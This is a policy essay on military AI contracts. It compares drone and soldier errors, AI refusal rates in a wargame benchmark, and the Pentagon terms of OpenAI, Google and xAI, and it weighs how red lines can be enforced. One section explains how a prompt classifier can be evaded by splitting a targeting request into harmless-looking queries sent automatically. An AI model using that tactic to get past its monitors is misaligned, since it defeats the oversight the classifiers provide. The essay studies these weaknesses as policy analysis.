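Defenders of AI weapons can fairly answer that soldiers also make terrible mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's computer system had correctly recorded it climbing. In 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a Taliban-held building and killed 42 people. A drone doesn't get frightened or tired, and its commander can let it wait for a second look when waiting would be too dangerous for a soldier.

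On this view, a weapon only has to be better than the people who would otherwise do the job. That is the right comparison for anyone who mainly cares how many people die, but the recent studies don't make it. Neither Drinkall nor Jensen and colleagues have a human baseline, as both acknowledge. Without one, we can't tell whether Claude's 92% in WARBENCH is better or worse than a tired brigade staff would have scored.

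Comparing average error rates would also miss the risk of many drones making the same mistake at once. If one soldier mistakes a crutch for a rifle, the next soldier may not, but every drone that runs the same model is likely to. An enemy who discovers the mistake can exploit it against the whole fleet. The drones could therefore make fewer mistakes than soldiers in a typical month and still make far worse mistakes in a single day than any group of soldiers would.

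The other reply is that general-purpose models are the wrong systems to judge by. An interceptor that only has to recognise incoming missiles has a much easier task than a model that must interpret a street scene, and engineers can test it on that task alone. This is a good reason not to apply the results for chatbots to every autonomous weapon. But specialised systems also fail. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado, which the system had classified as a missile, and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

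If specialised systems prove better, the case for involving a frontier AI company is also weaker. The military could keep Claude or ChatGPT for planning and buy target-recognition software from another supplier.

### What test results would satisfy each side

The Pentagon needs to know that a model will carry out lawful orders. In the WARBENCH tests, GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro 10.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 8.1%. These rates may not apply to the military, which can get versions adapted to its work. But they don't support excluding Anthropic and keeping its rivals on the grounds that Claude was unusually likely to refuse. A realistic trial would presumably satisfy the Pentagon if the model refused almost no lawful orders and made no more wrongful attacks than the crews now doing the work.

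Amodei used professional troops as his comparison, so a trial against them would also be the most relevant evidence for Anthropic. Testers could show trained crews and the weapon the same recorded scenes, with lawful targets as rare as on a real road. Some scenes should include decoys, jammed sensors or outdated records. Directive 3000.09 already requires realistic testing against adaptive adversaries, so the main additions would be the human crews and a pass mark agreed beforehand.

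The trial would have to be large. Suppose the crews wrongly attack in 2% of scenes and the weapon in 1%. The testers would need about 2,300 scenes for each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Anthropic would have good reason to require more than better average performance, because copies of a model share the same faults. It could require the weapon to do at least as well as the crews in every condition tested, and to hold fire when its information conflicts. None of these studies shows a general-purpose model meeting that standard, and the WARBENCH results on contradictory reports suggest that the models tested fall short of it. But most of the studies tested models from early 2026 or before, so newer models need to be tested separately.

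The department could object that a weapon which outperforms soldiers in nine conditions out of ten would save lives while engineers worked on the tenth. The obvious compromise is to approve it only for those nine, provided it can recognise the tenth and stop. Approval could then come much sooner for shooting down missiles over open sea than for targeting people in a town. Those who object to such targeting on grounds of dignity would still object, however well the weapon scored.

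## Whether a company can enforce its limits after delivery

A company that sets red lines for military use of its model still has to make sure they are followed once the model is running on a military network. The fullest public attempt to solve this problem is OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), posted on February 28 and updated on March 2. OpenAI named three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. To enforce them, it relies on the wording of the contract, cloud-only deployment (running the model in data centres and not on the weapon itself), a safety stack that it controls, staff with security clearances, and the right to terminate the contract.

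OpenAI claimed that its deal had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments", including Anthropic's. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, argued on X that Anthropic relied mainly on its usage policy because its classified models ran with reduced safeguards. "Usage policies, on their own, are not a guarantee of anything," she wrote, according to Kahn. She was right, and the wording in OpenAI's contract is not a guarantee on its own either.

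### The weapons clause

OpenAI's red line on weapons has no conditions: "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." The contract is much weaker. It lets the department use the model "for all lawful purposes" and bars the model from "independently" directing such weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause therefore forbids nothing unless another rule already requires human control.

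The most important of those other rules is Directive 3000.09, which requires only "appropriate" human judgment. A Pentagon lawyer could reasonably conclude that this doesn't require human control of a drone on an hour-long patrol. If appropriate judgment is a kind of human control, as a defender of the contract could argue, then the clause always applies, but OpenAI would have obtained only what the directive already required.

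The word "independently" also makes the clause narrower than the red line, as some invented cases show.

| Use of the model | Red line in the post | Contract clause |
|---|---|---|
| It directs a drone that attacks trucks unsupervised, and a rule requires human control | Barred | Barred |
| The same, but no rule requires human control | Barred | Allowed |
| It directs an autonomous drone while an operator watches and can call off the attack | Barred | Probably allowed |
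| It ranks targets and an officer approves each one | Allowed | Allowed |

The contract also cites the directive's requirement to test any AI used in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. That sentence would have little purpose if OpenAI's models could never be used in such systems, though it may just be standard wording.

Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who works on keeping powerful models aligned with human intentions, wrote on X that the company had agreed to "all lawful purposes" and then added "window dressing" to make the agreement seem more restrictive. Boaz Barak, an alignment colleague, replied to critics that OpenAI meant its red lines and was "not looking for loopholes", but admitted that "the devil is in the details", according to The Decoder. Barak may well be sincere, but the Pentagon will also interpret the contract, and it had just broken with Anthropic over limits that went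 beyond the law.

Gao's description fits the weapons clause, whose published text forbids only what law or Pentagon policy already forbids. His description is too harsh for the whole agreement if OpenAI can in fact refuse requests and keep its models off drones, because no law gives it those powers.

### The March 2 update

Altman admitted within days that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The company and the department then added two sentences on domestic surveillance, but they announced no change to the weapons clause.

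The new sentences prohibit "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including "deliberate" tracking, whether or not the data was bought from brokers. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, argues that these two words could undo much of the protection. US Special Operations Command once bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of them were American, the military obtained the movements of nearly a million Americans, arguably without intending to. The government has also long held that "surveillance" means collecting data, not searching data it already has.

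The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This limit is more useful because it depends on who the user is, which is easier to check than what the user intends. But Laperruque asks whether an intelligence agency could have another part of the department run a request for it, and OpenAI's post doesn't address this.

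### Whether the contract fixes today's rules

OpenAI expected the objection that the Pentagon could rewrite its policies. It replied that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", and that its models must therefore stay within those standards even if the rules change. Mulligan made the same argument on X.

Charles Bullock, a senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, was not convinced that the limits on weapons in OpenAI's contract would last. He wrote that the department "can, of course, change its own policies whenever it wants", and that the published language does not oblige it to follow the existing policy forever. He thought OpenAI had a better case on surveillance, where the contract seems to bind the department to existing interpretations of existing laws. He also warned that nobody could judge how firm the limits were without seeing the whole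 contract, which OpenAI says government rules prevent it from publishing.

The published wording supports Bullock on weapons. The contract's sentence about testing gives the directive's date, January 25, 2023, but the clause about human control refers only to "Department policy". Without a date, that could easily mean whatever the policy is on the day of the attack. The missing date began to matter in practice in June, when Trump ordered an update of the directive.

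Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, the contract protects the company only against a later loosening of the rules. The 2023 directive bans no category of autonomous weapon, so a contract that preserved it forever would still permit any weapon that passed the directive's tests and reviews.

### Attacks that a cloud model could still help with

OpenAI also replies that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because the contract covers only the cloud, and such weapons would require edge deployment, meaning a model on the weapon itself. This is a good argument for drones that have to operate despite jamming, because a model in a data centre can't choose a target for a drone that has lost its link.

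A weapon is fully autonomous if no human takes part in the decision, wherever the computer is. A drone with a working satellite link could send pictures to a data centre, where a model could choose a lorry and send back the order to attack. The delay might make this useless against an incoming missile, but it would hardly matter against a parked lorry. Cloud-only deployment makes such a weapon less useful in a hard fight, but only the contract and the safety stack could rule it out.

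A cloud model can also contribute to an attack before the drone takes off. Suppose it ranks 300 buildings overnight, an officer approves the top 40 in the morning, and a planner loads their coordinates into missiles. The model never leaves the data centre, but its ranking largely determines which buildings the missiles hit. US forces reportedly used Claude in roughly this way in Iran. A cloud model could also write software for a drone, or label the thousands of images that engineers need to train a smaller model to run on board.

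OpenAI doesn't claim to prevent all of this. Its July principles don't rule out work on targeting, and its red line covers only autonomous weapons. The "cloud-only" commitment restricts where the models run, but doesn't stop them from being used to help kill people. It also applies only to models supplied under this contract, and anyone can run OpenAI's open-weight models on a drone.

### What the safety stack can see

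Another advantage of cloud deployment is that every request passes through software OpenAI controls. Kahn reported that classifiers would screen prompts and refuse any that seemed to cross a red line, and that OpenAI might also train its models further so that they wouldn't easily comply with such prompts. If an officer asked a model to steer an armed drone at a crowd without human supervision, the request should fail. OpenAI says this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that the department respects the red lines.

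A classifier often can't determine the purpose of a request from its text. An analyst might ask which vehicles in a photograph have tracks, then which of them have moved since Tuesday, then how to convert their positions to another map grid. A military historian could ask all three questions. The answers could also be combined into a target list, and a program that sends the requests automatically could attack everything on the list without a person reading it.

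Forbidden requests would also be rare, which makes them hard to catch without blocking lawful ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one request in 10,000 crosses a red line, and that the classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would catch 95 of the 100 forbidden ones and also block about 10,000 lawful ones. A commander would find that intolerable. OpenAI could make the classifier less sensitive, but then more forbidden requests would get through.

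Pressure to make that trade seems to have begun before the deal. The Pentagon asked for models with "minimal refusal rates" in an updated version of OpenAI's 2025 agreement. A separate paper shows that OpenAI and the government signed an expanded version with the same number on February 6. OpenAI told The Intercept that the document containing that phrase was an early draft, that the company had rejected the phrase, and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. The Pentagon denies that the phrase is in any active contract with OpenAI.

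The government's handling of this does not inspire confidence. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said that it was not final and that the correct version would follow. The Intercept had not received that version when it published its story in September. OpenAI's account is plausible, since customers often ask for more than they get. But in the contract OpenAI signed on February 27, the government blacked out everything under the heading where the phrase had appeared in the other document.

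OpenAI's public promise allows it to supply a model that refuses fewer requests than the public version of ChatGPT. The company said that it would not supply "guardrails off" models or models without safety training, and that it keeps "full discretion" over the safety stack. A model with safety training can still answer questions about air strikes that the public version turns down, and OpenAI could use its discretion to loosen the filters. The contract protects the company's right to refuse, but outsiders cannot tell how often it uses that right.

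OpenAI had not finished the safeguards when it began to rely on them publicly. In early March, Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) described the technical systems as ones the company planned to build.

### Engineers and shared information

OpenAI also promised that engineers with security clearances would work alongside the government's staff, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". These people could notice uses that a classifier misses. For example, an engineer who helps a unit connect the model to its targeting software will know what the software is for, and can refuse to continue or warn cleared colleagues.

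Whether it works depends on details that OpenAI hasn't published, such as how many people will do this, which requests they will see and whether anyone needs their approval. A clearance normally gives people access only to what they need for their job, so an engineer who repairs the system may never hear about a strike that used it. The engineers are also there to help the customer, and someone who has spent months making a tool work for a unit may find it hard to report that unit. Secrecy law would stop the engineers from telling the public.

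The information-sharing and risk-forecasting terms in the 2025 contracts, which Biddle described, may not help a company much in enforcing a red line. The company needs to know what soldiers asked the model to do, and it won't learn that from discussing future risks.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Biddle that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and that independent assessment would serve the public better. Her objection also applies to OpenAI's cleared researchers. If they found that the Pentagon had crossed a red line, they would report it to an employer that wants to keep the contract and has told the public that such a breach "cannot happen".

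### Ending the contract

OpenAI's last resort is to end its agreement with the government. It wrote that it "could terminate" it if the government broke the terms, as with any contract, but that it didn't expect this to happen. Termination can quickly stop the government from using the model if the company runs it in the cloud, but not if the company has handed over the weights.

To use its right to terminate the contract, OpenAI would have to learn of a violation and show that it was one. That is difficult because the weapons clause permits whatever the department's policy permits. If a model directed a drone that killed a family, and the department's lawyers had decided that no rule required human control, the department would not have broken the contract, so the right to terminate, as OpenAI describes it, would not apply.

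A company's threat to leave can still restrain a customer who badly needs its product. Zvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, points out that nobody outside knows how much of Anthropic's protection came from its contract and how much from its working relationship with the department and its ability to withdraw. The ability to withdraw gave the company a lot of leverage when Claude was the only model on the classified networks, but it gives less now that the department can switch between suppliers. After what happened to Anthropic, any company thinking of leaving must also consider that the government may punish it.

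### Google's and xAI's terms

Google's April 27 agreement also allows any lawful use. It gives the department API access, so the department's own software can send requests to Gemini directly. The Next Web quotes the agreement as stating that the system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control".

Google's wording is broader than OpenAI's clause in that it adds "(including target selection)" after autonomous weapons. It also doesn't depend on whether some other rule requires human control. But it uses "should not", which reads more like advice than the "shall not" or "will not" that contracts normally use for a prohibition. Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from Google DeepMind over the deal, called the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and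 the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). A Google spokesperson told Axios that the company remained committed to the principle, in nearly the same words as the contract.

"Appropriate" oversight is as vague here as in Directive 3000.09. Laperruque warns of systems where a human is in the loop "in name only", and cites Lavender, the Israeli military's targeting system. Lavender's operators spent less than a minute on each target, and one said they added only "a stamp of approval". Axios reported that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for human review. That would prevent the fastest approvals, but an officer could still spend 20 seconds on each target and approve them all.

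Google has no veto over lawful operational decisions, as the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* also reported. The lack of a veto is less damaging than the term on safety settings, because OpenAI and Anthropic have said that they don't want to control operations either. Google has to help change its filters when the government asks, while OpenAI says that it decides what its own filters block. The government can therefore ask Google to remove the safeguard that would refuse a forbidden request, and on an air-gapped network Google wouldn't see how the model was used afterward.

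Very little is known about xAI's terms. Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* reported that xAI had accepted the same "any lawful" language. DW reported that the Pentagon's May 1 announcement, which used the phrase "lawful operational use", included xAI's parent, SpaceX. SecurityWeek reported that one company in that group said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations, but didn't name the company. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the classified-network contracts of every company except OpenAI.

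| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose | Reportedly any lawful use |
| Autonomous weapons | Barred only where a rule requires human control | "Should not" be used without appropriate oversight | No public wording |
| Safety settings | OpenAI decides | Google must help change them on request | Not public |
| Company staff with clearances | Promised | Not public | Not public |

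OpenAI appears to have the strongest position of the three, mostly because of the safety stack, but this comparison relies on the company's own description of its contract. The Intercept (2026) complained in March that the company had released only snippets of the contract, and that without the rest, OpenAI's case amounted to "Trust me".

### Secrecy and the raid in Venezuela

US forces reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 raid on Nicolás Maduro, but the public doesn't know what for. Claude might have summarised intercepted messages, planned helicopter routes or helped to choose which air defences to bomb. A company needs to know which of these uses took place to tell whether the customer kept to its terms. For example, if the old ban on planning missile and bomb strikes that Michael described was still in force, summarising messages would have been allowed, but helping to choose bombing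 targets would have broken the ban.

Anthropic was also a step removed from Claude's users, because the model had reached the classified networks through Palantir. When an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in an operation, apparently this one, the government later treated the question as evidence that the company wanted a veto. Amodei's assurance that Anthropic had no objection could cover only what he knew about.

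A company that can't see how the military uses its model will struggle to enforce any red line. It has to ask, and if asking makes it look disloyal, it will probably stop. Its limits then depend entirely on the customer's honesty. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) expects that the government would never call Google to say it had used Gemini in a bombing. He adds that Amodei still doesn't know what part, if any, Claude played in the strike on the school in Minab.

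The Pentagon has good reasons for much of this secrecy. Soldiers can die if the plan for a raid leaks, and a company with thousands of employees and foreign customers would struggle to keep it secret. But the Pentagon could let a few cleared auditors inspect the records afterwards and tell the company only whether the operation broke the terms.

Turner wrote a 25-page proposal along these lines before Google signed. It included binding limits on autonomous targeting, which still allowed missile defence, and an auditing procedure designed to respect classification. A review body under Google's chief scientist would have advised on contracts. Two of its seven seats would have gone to the cloud division, which sells to the government. The body could have delayed a deal by up to 10 days. Management could have overruled it, but a yearly report to Google's AI employees would have disclosed when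 that happened. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. Turner says they never gave him an answer.

The review body would still have been part of Google, with the same conflict of interest that Khlaaf objects to. Turner has since called for independent auditors as well, in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. Auditors who read the logs weeks later couldn't prevent the first forbidden strike and could only judge it against the contract. If the contract permits whatever the department's policy permits, they might confirm that a model had chosen and attacked targets on its own but have no violation to report.

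## Whether narrow exceptions stay narrow

Even a company that can enforce its limits can loosen them one exception at a time. In the formula that compares the harms of joining and refusing, the precedent cost C stands for the later, less justified work that an exception encourages. Since the 1970s, economists have studied the similar question of whether a government should bind itself to fixed rules or decide case by case.

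### Why the best decision each time can go wrong

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government can do worse with discretion than with a rule, even if it means well and knows exactly what its decisions will do. Until then, as Fischer (1988) explained in a review of the debate, discretion seemed to have a decisive advantage, because someone with discretion could make any good decision that a rule would prescribe.

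One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. If people knew that the government would never build dams and levees there, they would live elsewhere. But once the houses exist, the government's best choice is to protect them. People can predict this, so they build, and the government pays for the levees. Each government decision is reasonable at the time, but a ban on building would have led to a better result.

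Their main example is inflation. In their model, unemployment is

u = λ(xᵉ − x) + u*

where x is inflation, xᵉ is the inflation people expected, u* is the natural rate of unemployment and λ is a positive number. A government can push unemployment below u* only by producing more inflation than people expected. But people know that it is tempted to do so and expect the higher inflation, so unemployment stays at u*. The country gets more inflation and no extra jobs. A government that had to keep prices stable would have done better.

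The government in these examples runs into trouble even though it isn't short-sighted, because other people have already acted on their prediction of its decision by the time it decides.

A military customer can make the same kind of prediction about an AI company. Suppose the customer is planning an air-defence system. It can spend two years making the system work with a human approving each shot, or it can rely on a frontier model firing by itself and ask the company for an exception when war comes. The table gives invented scores for the harm in that war.

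| | The company decides when asked | The company never makes exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| The customer has prepared an alternative | 25 | 25 |
| The customer relies on the model | 40 | 60 |

If the customer relies on the model, the company should grant the exception, because the harm is 40 if it does and 60 if it refuses. But a customer who expects an exception has little reason to pay for the alternative, while one who is certain of a refusal prepares, which lowers the harm to 25. A company that never makes exceptions therefore gets the better result, even though refusing would be the worse choice once an unprepared customer was under attack. The extra harm is separate from C, because it comes from the customer's failure to prepare, before the company has granted anything.

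Michael spent three months presenting scenarios to Anthropic, which fits this account. The effort would have been pointless with a company that never granted exceptions, but he knew that Anthropic did.

The comparison with flood plains has a weakness, because a customer who expects a refusal can prepare by finding another supplier, as the Pentagon did after Anthropic refused. If that supplier is less careful, the 25 in the table could easily be 50, and the fixed rule would then do worse than the exception. The argument for a fixed rule is therefore strongest for a company that is hard to replace.

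### The case for deciding each time

Some emergencies surprise everyone, so the customer has no alternative ready however strict the company has been. Let q be the chance that a fixed rule has led the customer to prepare for the emergency that actually comes. With the scores in the table, the rule does better when

25q + 60(1 − q) < 40, which gives q > 0.57

Altman's refusal to say never makes most sense if q is low.

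Rules can also forbid more than they were meant to. Until January 2024, OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses of its models. By then, the company was working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on. Few people who worry about autonomous weapons would object to that project, but Army Technology quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that it "was not clear" whether the old policy allowed such work.

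A rule that the company is bound to abandon may be worse than no rule. Until then, it misleads the public and employees who took the job because of it. A customer who expects the company to give in also won't prepare an alternative, so the rule loses its main benefit.

In the flood-plain example, the solution is a law that residents can't repeal, but a company can rewrite its own usage policy at any time.

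### Google's pledge

Thousands of Google employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking Pichai to cancel the company's work on drone footage for Project Maven, and dozens resigned the following month (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). Google then confirmed it would not renew the contract. It published its AI principles days later, on June 7 (CBS News, *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*).

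Google listed weapons among the applications it "will not design or deploy", which was a rule in the economists' terms. It kept discretion over most other technologies with a material risk of harm and would go ahead if it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks", but it made no such allowance for weapons. It would still work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

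On February 4, 2025, Google dropped its rule against weapons work but kept its discretion to judge individual projects. In *Responsible AI*, the post that announced the new principles, the company promised to assess specific work by "whether the benefits substantially outweigh potential risks". The post doesn't mention weapons. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred it to the company's blog, according to Fortune (2025).

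The post gives two reasons that could relate to weapons. The first is that AI has become a general-purpose technology. That is true and makes the pledge harder to apply, but it is hardly a reason to start designing weapons. The second is "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", which Google thinks democracies should win. This explains the change better, since a company that wants democracies to win has a motive to supply their armies.

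Customer pressure is harder to establish. Google revised the principles a few weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration and five months before it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The timing suggests pressure, but no public document shows that the government asked for the change. Google (2026) later attributed the change to its "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks", which is too vague to test.

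The pledge had some value, since it lasted for more than six and a half years. Google still declined some work after the pledge ended, leaving the drone contest in February 2026 after an ethics review. But the employees who objected to the classified contract that April could no longer point to a written promise that Google was breaking.

### OpenAI's steps from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's old policy prohibited both "weapons development" and "military and warfare". On January 10, 2024, the company removed the ban on "military and warfare" but kept a ban on using its service to "develop or use weapons", as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) describes that day's revision as making the policies "clearer" and adding "more service-specific guidance", but doesn't mention that the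 military ban was removed.

After The Intercept asked about the change, a spokesperson said that OpenAI wanted to pursue national security work that fitted its mission. The prospect of new customers therefore explains the change better than any new fact about war or weapons. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Lancaster University who studies AI, thought the new wording would let OpenAI support military operations as long as it avoided weapons development "narrowly defined".

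OpenAI went further within eleven months. On December 4, 2024, it announced a partnership with Anduril to "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real time", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024). OpenAI's models would be trained on Anduril's data about drone threats. The project was to focus on drones, but the press release, reposted in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), also mentions threats from "legacy manned platforms", meaning crewed aircraft.

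If "respond" included shooting the drones down, this was weapons work, though few people would condemn work of this kind. OpenAI's policy still barred users from developing or using weapons, and the changelog lists no revision between January 2024 and January 2025. The company must have thought either that the ban didn't cover air defence or that it could exempt a partner from it.

OpenAI then moved onto classified networks in February 2026, and in July it declined to rule out work on targeting. Each step was defensible and made the next one look small. Competition seems to have mattered more by then, since Altman cited both China and xAI. The models had also become far more useful to armies. In January 2024 The Intercept wrote that nothing OpenAI then offered could plausibly kill someone directly. The improvement explains why the Pentagon wanted the models, but it also made a limit on weapons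 more necessary than it had been when ChatGPT mostly wrote text.

OpenAI's policy in force since November 20, 2026, bans "weapons development, procurement, or use". It also bans national security uses that OpenAI hasn't reviewed and approved. But OpenAI may grant particular partners "case-by-case exceptions" after considering the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments. An exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. The Pentagon can therefore try to negotiate an exception to a ban that binds hobbyists completely.

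### Anthropic's exceptions and its refusal

Anthropic kept its general ban and wrote exceptions to it. In 2024 it let selected government agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, for instance to warn of possible military action early enough for diplomats to prevent it. Its bans on "the design or use of weapons", disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations stayed in place. The exception applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a low tier in Anthropic's ranking of models by how dangerous they could be. This limit was well designed because the permission wouldn't automatically extend to a more capable model.

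The written terms had hardly changed by December 2025. Anthropic's help page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* still listed the ban on designing or using weapons among the restrictions on government customers. It also described what the company would consider before granting an exception, including how well its models suited the task and how much independent, democratic oversight the agency had.

The military's use of Claude had grown much faster than the page suggests. In June 2025 Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models and expected the government to use them for operational support and strategic planning as well as intelligence, according to The Washington Times (2025). AI Spectrum India reported that the uses included cyber operations by February 2026. In the contract talks that winter, Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions, so its ban on designing or using any weapon now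 covered only fully autonomous ones.

Better models may explain some of this, since Anthropic considers whether a model is suited to the task. Customer pressure is the obvious explanation for the concessions in the talks.

Anthropic then refused to concede its last two limits, even after the supply chain risk designation and despite losses it estimates in the billions of dollars. This is the best evidence that a company's limits can survive severe pressure. The limits were simple, and Amodei had defended them under his own name, so everyone would have noticed if he had given way. Kydland and Prescott recommended simple, easily understood rules for the same reason. OpenAI's 2023 policy was also simple, but the company was able to drop it in an unannounced rewrite.

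One refusal that has lasted about nine months is limited evidence, and this one can expire when the technology improves. It is also all that remains of a much broader ban. Someone who relied on the help page in December 2025 would have been wrong about most of Anthropic's position on weapons two months later.

### Rotblat and the Manhattan Project

A narrow exception also has to end when the reason for it disappears. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is a hard test case for whether people stop the work when that happens.

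Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because Germany might build a bomb first. He persuaded himself that the Allies needed one to threaten retaliation, and he never intended them to use it, "not even against the Germans" (quoted in Miller, 2005, *Leaving the Manhattan Project*). His reasoning was a version of the constrained-scenarios argument, with a clear trigger.

Rotblat soon had doubts. *Joseph Rotblat* quotes his recollection that he kept working because he "could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut". In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, said over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. Late that year Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb, so he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

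Miller describes Joseph Rotblat as the only physicist who left the Manhattan Project on ethical grounds. *Rotblat Account*, a partial reprint of his 1985 article by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, gives his colleagues' reasons for staying. The most common, he wrote, was scientific curiosity. These colleagues wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others would put off the debate until Japan had surrendered, because they thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war quickly. Some agreed the project should have stopped but were afraid for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

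Of these reasons, only the one about Japan is a serious argument that continuing was right, and it replaced the original purpose with a new one. Curiosity and ambition would have kept people working whatever happened in Germany. An AI company's engineers have both motives, and its managers also want to protect revenue.

Rotblat was writing forty years later about people who had made the opposite choice, so he may have judged them harshly. But he was no easier on himself. He wasn't an absolute pacifist, and he wrote that in a similar situation "I cannot guarantee that I would not behave in the same way".

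Rotblat also left late. He wrote in *The Early Days of Pugwash* (2001) that Germany had practically abandoned its bomb project as early as 1942. The danger that justified his work had largely disappeared about two years before he found out. He depended on whatever intelligence reached him at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's laboratory. A company that agrees to help until a threat has passed may likewise have to rely on its customer to find out whether the threat still exists.

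Rotblat's departure also could not influence anyone else at the time. Security officers had compiled a file of allegations that he planned to give the Soviets the secret of the bomb. Their chief conceded that the file was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

### What would keep an exception narrow

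A company should write down what would trigger an exception before anyone asks for one, and it should choose a trigger that the customer can't bring about. "No other system can do the job" is a poor trigger by itself, because a customer can meet it by neglecting the alternatives. An armed attack on an ally is a better one. The company could also require evidence that the customer had tried to develop an alternative before the attack. The same document should state what ends the exception. Rotblat knew when to leave the Manhattan Project because he had joined out of fear that Germany was building an atomic bomb, and he later learned that it wasn't. If he had joined "to defend democracy", no single fact could have shown him that his reason for being there had ended.

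Somebody outside the company should judge whether the trigger has occurred. OpenAI now reviews requests itself, and Anthropic's decision rests on "Anthropic's judgment", according to its help page. An outside panel would need security clearances and access to the customer's intelligence. Without them, it could learn as late as Rotblat did that a threat had ended. Its members should have no financial or scientific stake in the work. They would also have to keep asking whether the danger still existed, which was nobody's job at Los Alamos.

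An exception with an end date lapses unless someone renews it. Rotblat had to ask permission to leave, while his colleagues could stay without deciding anything. If the project had needed a new justification every six months, its leaders would have had to state at the end of 1944 that the bomb was now meant for Japan. They would probably have won approval, but for a new exception with a new purpose. Like termination, though, an end date stops the use of a model only while the company controls the servers.

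The company must also be willing to leave, as Altman promised OpenAI would be if the Pentagon broke the rules. But in a letter to Amnesty International in May, OpenAI (2026) wrote only that it would "work with the Department to remediate" any noncompliant activity it identified. That may be sensible for a minor breach, but a customer has less reason to avoid breaches if it expects every one to end in remediation.

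Publishing exceptions makes it harder to widen them unnoticed. OpenAI's current policy has no provision on publishing the exceptions the company grants. A company could disclose how many exceptions it has granted, what kinds of use they cover and when they expire, without revealing any operation. Secrecy mainly keeps this information from employees and the public, because a government that has received an exception already knows about it. That weakens the objection that disclosure would advertise exceptions to customers and encourage them not to prepare.

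Kydland and Prescott also suggested making rules slow to change, for example by delaying new tax and monetary rules for two years. OpenAI gave 30 days' notice of its latest revision, more than it gave in January 2024. A much longer delay before loosening any limits on weapons would give employees, legislators and customers time to respond.

All these devices take time, and an ally under attack may not have it. Kydland and Prescott allowed for faster changes in emergencies, but that leaves open who decides what counts as an emergency. A company could let an emergency exception start at once and lapse after, say, 30 days unless the outside panel confirmed it. If the company had to approve each use, it would be far too slow for Michael's 90-second missile attack, so it would have to approve missile defence as a category beforehand and let the panel review the uses later.
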